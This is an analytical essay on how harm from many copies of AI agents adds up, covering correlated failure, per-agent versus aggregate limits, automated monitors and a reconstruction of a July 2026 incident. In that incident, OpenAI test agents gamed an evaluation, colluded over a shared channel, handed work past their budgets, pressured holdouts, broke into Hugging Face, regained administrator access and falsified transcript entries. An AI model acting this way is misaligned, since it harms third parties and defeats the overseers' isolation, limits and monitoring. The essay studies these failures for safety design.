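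An agent-hour differs from a human hour, however, in large part because agents wait for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports Anthropic's finding that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. If that share held for all 30,000 agents, they would be active for only 144,000 hours a day, or slightly less than two careers. The share may well be lower, because agents that work in the background presumably wait for people less often.

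Agents also don't seem to act very often. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Thirty thousand agents running all month would total about 22 million hours, so if the two figures cover the same agents, each made around 45 decisions an hour, or less than one a minute. A decision could be a trivial command or a long piece of code, so this rate is weak evidence of how much they achieved.

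Counts of agent-hours also depend on who does the counting and what they include. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the company's staff at more than 3,500. If each employee worked forty hours a week, interactive agents would work about 840,000 hours a week, whereas 30,000 agents running all week would work about 5 million. Agents that work without an employee in the conversation may explain the difference, but the two counts may also define a working agent differently.

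Output did not rise everywhere in proportion to agent-hours. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the ratio in Anthropic's research organisations as 19 to one. It also reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved changes to software) per engineer rose about 5.1 times, deals closed per salesperson 1.7 times and invoices processed per accounts employee 1.4 times. Some of that increase may have other causes, but the pattern fits Amdahl's law, since a salesperson has to wait for customers to decide.

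An agent can also produce more in an active hour than a person can. An instance writing 50 tokens a second produces about 200 characters a second. At the 1 bit per character that Zheng and Meister use for English, that is 200 bits per second, about twenty times their estimate for a person. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Those hours are the time the task takes a skilled person, and METRLY requires the model to succeed only about half the time. An agent might therefore do two days of a person's work in an afternoon, or spend the afternoon on it and fail. Nine careers a day is a fair measure of how long the agents run, but it doesn't show how much work or damage they could do.

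### What still limits the total

It would be a mistake to conclude that copying makes the possible harm unlimited. With the number of instances added, the product formula becomes:

total harm ≤ instances × harm per active hour × active hours × leverage

Every instance needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for both. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI with no computing power "cannot even run". Even for his imaginary Duplicator, Karnofsky assumes that each copy costs something to make, and he expects growth to stop eventually for lack of atoms or energy.

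Access can limit harm more tightly than chips do. The thousand copies of the refund clerk could lose $40 million in a day only if the shop had that much money and gave them access to it. If the account holds $100,000, the copies can lose at most $100,000, however many are running, and a copy without permission to issue refunds cannot add to the loss.

The physical world also imposes delays that more instances can't always shorten. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, according to i-SCOOP's account of the DeepMind report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* lists other things that greater intelligence can't hurry, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or turning a stranger into an old friend. The protection these delays give depends on the harm. Someone making a biological weapon has to wait for cultures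 to grow. A swindler who needs several weeks to win a victim's trust also has to wait, but a thousand instances can each work on a different victim during those weeks.

These limits differ from the human ones in how fast they can change. A person can't add hours to the day, but an operator with money can rent more chips in minutes if a supplier has them free. The world's total stock of chips grows much more slowly, because new chip factories and power stations take years to build. One operator's limit can therefore rise tenfold in an afternoon while the limit for all operators together barely changes. Because AI agents depend on chips, some people also propose deliberately limiting computing power as a safeguard.

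The cost of a task can fall without any new chips. Anthropic says that on one benchmark of long coding tasks, its model Opus 5.5 cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5. The same budget would pay for about four and a half times as many solved tasks. On typical workloads the saving was 40 per cent, enough to pay for about two-thirds more work. Access can change even faster, because an administrator can widen every agent's permissions with a single setting. If the agents earn or steal money, their operator can spend it on running more of them.

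A lasting shortage of energy or chips could still slow all this down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the trends have not flattened so far.

### Can defenders copy agents too?

A natural objection is that defenders can copy agents as easily as attackers can. If thieves ran a thousand instances to commit fraud, a bank could run a thousand to look for it, and banks usually have more money and chips than thieves do.

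Anthropic already does a version of this with its own agents. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of roughly a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. No team of people could have read a billion decisions in a month. A monitor of this kind could respond within the 29 seconds that the shop's supervisor had to notice a thousand clerks going wrong at once.

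Such checking does not have to use as much computing power as the work it checks. During a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research on safety work, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic called these figures conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, because it classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety work includes more than monitoring, so checking alone may use a smaller share. However, these figures don't measure how many harmful actions got past the monitor, which matters most for the objection.

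Suppose the shop adds a monitor that catches 99 per cent of wrong refunds before the money leaves. One clerk making $40,000 of wrong refunds a day then costs the shop $400 a day. A thousand copies making the same mistakes cost it $400,000 a day, even if the shop runs a thousand copies of the monitor and checks every refund. The extra monitors let the shop keep up with the volume, but they don't make each check more accurate, and copies of one monitor tend to miss the same errors. The daily loss would fall back to $400 only if the monitor missed just one wrong refund in 100,000.

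Copying defenders can offset copying attackers when checking takes few resources and is accurate and early enough to stop the action. Card payments come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the bank sees every transaction, can refuse it, and can often reverse a mistake. A person's savings are harder to protect if a swindler persuades them to hand over cash, because no bank's agent sees that happen. Copied defenders also help less when the harm is irreversible, or when the attacker needs only one success in many attempts.

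Defence can also depend on things that nobody can copy. An agent may find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes, but the hospital still has to test the repair and choose a time when it can safely restart its machines. A bank's agents have to obey the law and can't simply break into a thief's server, while the thief's agents may ignore the law. Many potential victims have no defending agents, and a large bank's spare computing power doesn't protect a small charity unless someone decides to share it.

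People's attention is scarce even at Anthropic. Mint reports that a second monitoring system there, which checks transcripts after the agents have acted, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people. If the number of agents grew a thousandfold and the same share of cases still needed human judgement, a company with about 3,500 employees would have 50,000 cases a week to review.

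## How does harm add up across copies with the same flaw?

A thousand copies of the refund clerk can lose a thousand times as much as she could, because every wrong refund pays out different money. For N instances over a stated period,

aggregate harm = harm by instance 1 + harm by instance 2 + … + harm by instance N

This sum is right when each instance damages something different and the damage it does doesn't depend on what the others do. The average total harm is then the sum of each instance's average harm, even if the instances tend to fail together.

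Other harms overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to agents, mentions that agents in working products have deleted live databases by mistake. Suppose a thousand agents share a database that would cost $1 million to lose, and each has a one in a thousand chance of deleting it this year. Adding up their expected losses gives $1 million. But the database can be lost only once. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deletes it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the expected loss is about $632,000. With ten thousand agents, the sum would be $10 million, but the expected loss would stay just under $1 million.

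Adding up the harm from each instance can also give too low a total, because some harms begin only when enough instances act together. Stein gives the examples of "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw money at once, and of agents that flood emergency phone lines. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay a tenth of its depositors. If one agent needlessly withdraws its customer's savings, nobody is harmed, so measuring the harm one agent at a time would give a total of zero. If a fifth of the depositors' agents did the same on one morning, the bank would run out of cash. Stein considers such risks from AI agents mostly theoretical so far. The Morris worm caused harm in a similar way in 1988, when computers that could have run one copy without much trouble crashed because they were running many.

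### A thousand people and a thousand copies

A thousand clerks will read a shop's refund policy in almost as many ways. Some misread one clause and some another, and those who read it correctly may notice the others' mistakes. They also get tired on different days. A dishonest manager who wanted them all to cheat would have to persuade each one, and some would refuse or tell someone.

A thousand instances with the same weights and the same instructions will interpret a refund policy in more or less the same way. If they misread a clause, they will tend to get every refund it applies to wrong, and none of them is likely to notice. If a dishonest manager finds a wording that gets one instance to cheat, the same wording will probably work on the rest.

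This contrast is one of degree. A thousand clerks who learned from the same bad manual would share its mistakes. Copies also differ in what they do, because models usually choose each token partly at random and the copies get different tasks. To work out the total harm, we need a measure of how much the copies fail together.

### The average day and the worst day

The usual measure is the correlation, r. It is 0 when one instance's failure is unrelated to another's, and 1 when either both fail or neither does. If each of N instances fails with probability p on a given day, and every pair has the same correlation, the average number of failures is Np and the variance is

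N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean. Each instance adds p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other instances. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, even a small correlation adds more to the variance than the individual contributions do when N is large enough.

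Take 10,000 agents that each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day:

| Correlation r | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 32 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | about 316 | 1 |

The last column is N divided by the term in square brackets. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a test of two agents, but it makes the total harm from 10,000 agents as unpredictable, relative to its average, as the total from 99 independent agents.

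If the failures are independent, the company that runs the agents can expect a day with 30 failures about once in ten thousand years. If the agents all fail together, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 10,000 fail. About 69 per cent of years would then pass without a failure. Even if the company knew that the long-run average was ten failures a day, it might reasonably think it could cope with that many.

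But the correlation alone does not show planners how bad the worst day could be, because different patterns of failure can have the same correlation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all the copies act identically with probability r and independently the rest of the time. If r is 0.01 and each day is a fresh draw, all 10,000 agents fail together about once in 274 years. Suppose instead that about 1.1 per cent of the agents fail on one day in eleven and none fail on other days. The average is still 10 failures a day and the correlation is still 0.01, but each bad day brings only about 110 failures.

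Correlation doesn't make every kind of harm worse. If 10,000 agents each have a one in a thousand daily chance of deleting a shared database and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly delete it on the first day. If they all fail together, the chance on any day is only one in a thousand. But suppose each mistake is a withdrawal from a bank, and it takes 1,000 simultaneous withdrawals to empty it. Independent mistakes would practically never reach that number, while perfectly correlated ones would reach it about once in three years. A shared flaw is therefore most dangerous when harm requires many agents to fail at once, or when society can absorb frequent small losses more easily than one enormous loss.

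### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables several components meant to back each other up. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all of them.

Suppose each of two backup generators fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third generator of the same type in the same room would barely help. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami left only one of the emergency diesel generators working. Engineers therefore try to make backups different from one another and keep them apart, rather than just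 adding more.

Programs can share flaws even when different people write them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, running each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

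Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But Ron and colleagues had deliberately varied the model, the agent software and the programming language. Forty-eight copies of one program would have failed on the same inputs, so a vote among them would not have reduced failures.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If they share a ranking, the second firm takes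 the next name on the list, and the errors that affected the first firm's choice affect its choice too. With separate assessors, the remaining applicants are judged independently before the second firm chooses. The firms' hires can therefore be worse overall with the shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own assessors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a simplified hiring market, using real résumés and job descriptions, in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms had random preferences, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model to fill the same job, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

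Some of those applicants presumably weren't qualified, so not every rejection was a mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work that found monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from. But monoculture does seem to make it much more common for applicants to be rejected everywhere.

### Measurements on copies of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) directly compared copies of one model with different models. In the test of copies, two instances of one model were given 6,000 tasks, with the second continuing the first one's work, and both were scored by fixed rules. The instances failed 39 and 37 per cent of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6 per cent of the tasks, but both failed 36.3 per cent. Both failed 90 per cent of the tasks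 that at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92.

The second instance may have inherited some of the first one's failures along with its work. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern when the instances worked separately, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the second instance with a different model reduced the 90 per cent to 74 or 79 per cent, depending on the model. The study's main weakness is that it used a fairly small model that failed about two tasks in five, which is too unreliable for serious work. Failures that happen once in a thousand days may be correlated very differently.

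Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. The correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on one benchmark and from 0.50 to 0.71 on the other. On the hardest questions of the first benchmark, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for the more capable GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation desirable because it makes an agent's results more predictable. That is reasonable for one agent, but the same consistency makes a thousand copies more likely to fail on the same questions.

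Copies still differ from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks and graded each run as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Depending on the agent, the grade varied between runs on 18 to 46 per cent of tasks.

Agreement among copies of a model can be only weak evidence that they are right, so comparing their answers may not catch their mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that drew 50 answers to each question from the same model. On 77 per cent of a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. That answer was wrong for 48 per cent of those questions.

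Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, help explain why copies fail together. They collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen fairly small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. But once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's usual error on each question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated, which suggests that copies fail together because they share that usual error.

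This makes it hard to apply any of these correlations to the 10,000 agents. In the experiments, every copy had the same task, while a company's agents usually have different customers and problems. On an ordinary day, the correlation between their failures could be close to zero even though they share weights. It would rise sharply when many of them met the same trigger, such as a software update, an unusual date or a widely forwarded email containing hidden instructions. A company would need long records of its own agents' failures to estimate how often that happens, and even those records might not include the worst day.

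### Does using different models help?

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if different companies had made them, so using several models may become less useful as the models improve.

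*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement: when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the variance calculation to five models that classified software packages. The number of "yes" answers per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 if the models had been independent, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.52. This probably overstates how often the models make the same errors, because they also agree when they are all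 correct.

Much of the agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can fool any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure averaged only about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure, and 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

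A related dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and reported that different models often produce strikingly similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after accounting for that. These corrections matter for explaining why models resemble one another, but they matter less for adding up harm, because a trap that fools every model causes the same loss whether or not the models have anything else in common.

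Mixing models therefore seems to reduce correlated failure but not eliminate it. It may help even less when agents influence one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary mathematical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, argues that agents that defer to each other more under stress can fail together even if they all run on different models. The agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face could exchange messages, and agents with that ability might spread a mistake this way.

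### One fix for every copy

Shared weights also make mistakes easier to correct. If a shop's thousand human clerks have all misread a clause, it has to correct each of them, and some will forget. With copies, it can change the instructions or the model once, and every new instance starts with the correction. A shared failure is also easier to notice. Ten unrelated mistakes a day among 10,000 agents might go unnoticed for years, but thousands in one hour would attract attention. For harms that build up slowly or can be reversed, copies may well be safer than people in this respect.

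The argument depends on somebody detecting the flaw before most of the harm is done. A thousand copies of the clerk at their worst lose $5 million an hour, so they lose about $833,000 if a fix takes ten minutes. The shop might recover some of that money, but any deaths the flaw causes are permanent.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a shared flaw sets a minimum on the average loss in the worst cases, and adding more agents never lowers that minimum. They also prove that only prevention, not detection or reversal, can reduce irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. The assumption doesn't hold for a monitor that blocks actions in advance, like Anthropic's, although copies of the monitor can also share a flaw.

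The fix also has to reach every copy. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Even if an operator controls all its machines, the failure may prevent them from receiving the fix. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

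## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face attack show about limits on single agents?

Agents that share a flaw can fail together without communicating. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each of them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, uses the agents' messages and transcripts to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety.

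### One task and one budget each

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. The limits applied to each agent separately. Each had its own task, its own isolated computing environment, a budget that limited how long it could work, and instructions to use only the specified flaw.

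Many of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that they all used. Late on 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

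The agent that started this message board did not know that other agents had begun leaving messages elsewhere in the same service about five hours earlier, so stopping it would probably not have stopped the others from communicating. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that newcomers immediately understood very terse messages. They suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

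The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test wanted. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

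On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part, some perhaps only briefly.

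A limit on what one agent can reach is much less effective when agents share what they find. Once the credentials were on the board, every agent there could use them, so the group could reach whatever any one member could.

### Work that outlasted its budget

The budgets seem to have limited individual agents. Agents used up their budgets and stopped, and neither account describes one that extended its own. But another agent could then take over the work.

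About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself on it. The new agent had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder noted in its reasoning that the new agent could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

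An always-on agent also leaves notes for its successor, but its operator arranges that handover. Nobody at OpenAI had arranged this handover, and the agent that started the project made it before its own budget ran out. That agent was still running later that day, when it tested a technique that another agent had posted. Its budget limited how many steps it could take itself, but not how much other agents could add to its project.

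The attack on Hugging Face developed in a similar way. On 9 July the founder asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and about a day later a different agent found some. A third agent was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators. The founder's successor played only a minor part. It was looking for a link to the test's own systems, and it seems to have lost interest after the agents it assigned to the search found nothing.

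The budgets could keep the agents' projects separate only while the agents had no way to pass work on. Without a shared channel, the founder's project would have ended with the founder, and no other agent would have received the credentials. The attack was therefore partly a failure of isolation. But isolation was also a limit that OpenAI applied to each agent, and one shared service undid it for 1,200 of them.

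### Agents with little left to lose

Because of the budgets, an agent near the end of its allowance had little chance of completing its own task, so the others had less to lose by asking it to take risks. The successor made some long-running agents recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others.

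On 9 July an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it for good, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everybody not to repeat it. The group lost one agent but learned to avoid the test, which a lone agent could not have done after crashing this way.

A lone agent also can't observe how its answer is scored, because its run ends when it submits. Several agents tried to arrange for scoring information to reach the board after their runs ended, but most of these attempts failed. One that succeeded, on 11 July, had help from perhaps a dozen other agents and revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

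Not every volunteer was close to its limit. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but agreed after others pressed it. It reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, since it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though they add that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult some of these were. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of their coordination may have distracted them more than it helped. They duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and drew confident conclusions from very little data. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The evidence that the group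 could do more than a lone agent is strongest for the experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them, since a lone agent could not have used the results, however large its budget.

### When one agent refused

Some agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the second agent dropped the idea.

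Such refusals rarely changed the outcome. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said that when some agents objected to tasks on ethical grounds, others continued the breach in their place. The Chinese army had to find other officers to replace General Xu, but the agents that replaced the objectors were already running.

Milgram's volunteers often refused after seeing others refuse, but agents on the board mostly saw others taking part. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

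The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, warned about this kind of problem in 2025. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe, because the group can have abilities or goals that no member has alone.

This makes it harder to interpret tests of single agents. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven agents would surely have made slower progress, but a single agent found the credentials, and the reduction might be smaller among agents already reading hundreds of requests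 for help.

### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. An automated analysis had identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board fell sharply. Most of the attack had wound down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

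Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended together. They think an external process probably ended them, because the agents had not been discussing a point at which many of their budgets would run out, and the runs that stopped came from two batches that started at different times. If so, that process acted as an aggregate limit, intended or not, because it stopped many agents at once regardless of how much budget each had left.

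This is the best evidence from the attack that a limit on the whole group can work where limits on its members did not. But the agents' activity on Hugging Face might have declined anyway, because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues give this as another reason for the decline.

The effect was also temporary. On 13 July some of the remaining agents, with a new coordinator, turned back to OpenAI's systems and obtained administrator access to the shared service. They also began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They then spread further into OpenAI's research systems.

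Stopping the agents left their messages in place, and erasing an earlier group's messages had not kept agents from writing new ones. That group had also built a message board, which OpenAI wiped on 6 July when it replaced the shared service. Less than a day after the tests restarted, agents were leaving one another messages again. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels, so the habit was in the model's weights and deleting messages did not remove it. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack.

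OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt every test of a given kind, or every agent of a given type, at once. It says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the break-in.

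### Does coordination add anything per token?

In Anthropic's 2026 study of multi-agent systems, agents that coordinated found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents that worked independently, when both used the same number of tokens. This is a reason not to overstate the importance of coordination. If the same were true of harmful work in general, one could measure how much harm a group can do by the total computing it uses. A thousand agents using a million tokens each could do as much harm as a hundred using ten million each, whether or not they were in contact.

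We can't tell from the Hugging Face attack whether this is so, because nobody ran the same agents for the same number of tokens without a message board. Wijk and colleagues say the group did more than a lone agent could, but they are comparing it with one long-lived agent. Anthropic compared coordinated agents with independent ones that had the same total budget, so both findings could be correct.

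They also concern different kinds of work. Each vulnerability an agent finds counts by itself, so agents can search separately and add up their results, apart from any duplicates. In a break-in, each step tends to depend on the last. One agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and others built on that. Had they all worked separately, each would have had to complete every step itself. Coordination may therefore add little per token when a job splits into independent pieces, but much more when agents can build on one another's discoveries.

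The amount of computing used is still informative, because OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. A cap on total tokens would have limited the number of attempts. But tens of thousands of agents used computing power on the same test and only about 700 joined the attack, so total computing use is a poor measure of the harm they did. A cap also would not have changed when the agents found one another, which is when separate test runs began to act as a group.

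### A test with the safeguards off

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and it did not yet monitor agents' reasoning in such tests. The impossible tasks also gave agents a strong incentive to cheat. OpenAI says 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model has solved.

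About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in its public version. One of these GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, so the research model's training doesn't account for the whole attack. Still, the case shows only that agents can combine in this way, not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

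The records are good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but record only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. Some transcripts break off early, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the runs that stopped on 12 July ended. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests.

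The three people studying the attack had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time. They could not run the research model. OpenAI chose the period they studied and withheld the sizes of the agents' budgets as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much computing the 700 agents used in total, or how low a shared allowance would have had to be to stop them.

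## Is a limit on each agent enough?

In July 2026, OpenAI's budgets limited how long each agent could work, but not what 700 agents did together. One incident can't prove that limits on each agent fail in general, but when harms add up, the total can grow with the number of agents even if each stays within its limit.

Suppose no agent may do more than B of harm over some period, and N agents run in that period. If their harms add up, then

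aggregate harm = harm by agent 1 + … + harm by agent N ≤ N × B

If a rule limits each agent to an amount of harm B, N agents can together do as much as N × B without any of them breaking the rule. An operator who may start any number of agents can start more than T / B of them, so their combined harm can exceed any total T, however large. A limit on each agent therefore doesn't limit the total unless something else limits N.

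Suppose a company switches off any agent once it has lost $1,000. With 5,000 agents, the company could still lose $5 million. To keep its total losses to $100,000, it would have to lower the limit to $20 per agent, and then to $10 if it later ran 10,000 agents. A company that recalculates the limit per agent whenever the number of agents changes is in effect limiting the total.

### How the total grows while every agent complies

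Running more agents at once is the obvious way to raise the total harm they could do, even if the operator intends none. For example, a company that doubles its agents to handle Christmas orders also doubles the harm they could do in the worst case.

Successors raise the total even if the number of agents running at once stays the same. If the company replaces its 5,000 agents every night and each new one starts with a fresh $1,000, 150,000 agents will have run after thirty days, and the worst case is $150 million. Counting the running agents would not reveal this increase.

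Agents can also split a harm into pieces that each stay within the limit. A $50,000 fraud would break the $1,000 limit if one agent committed it, but fifty agents can take $1,000 each. People split bank deposits in the same way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several deposits of $9,000. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, and banks must add up the cash a customer brings in on the same day.

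Sometimes each agent's part in a crime is harmless by itself. One agent finds out where somebody lives, another when they go on holiday, and another what kind of alarm they have. Someone who measured each agent's harm separately would find none until the burglary happened.

### When a ceiling on each agent is enough

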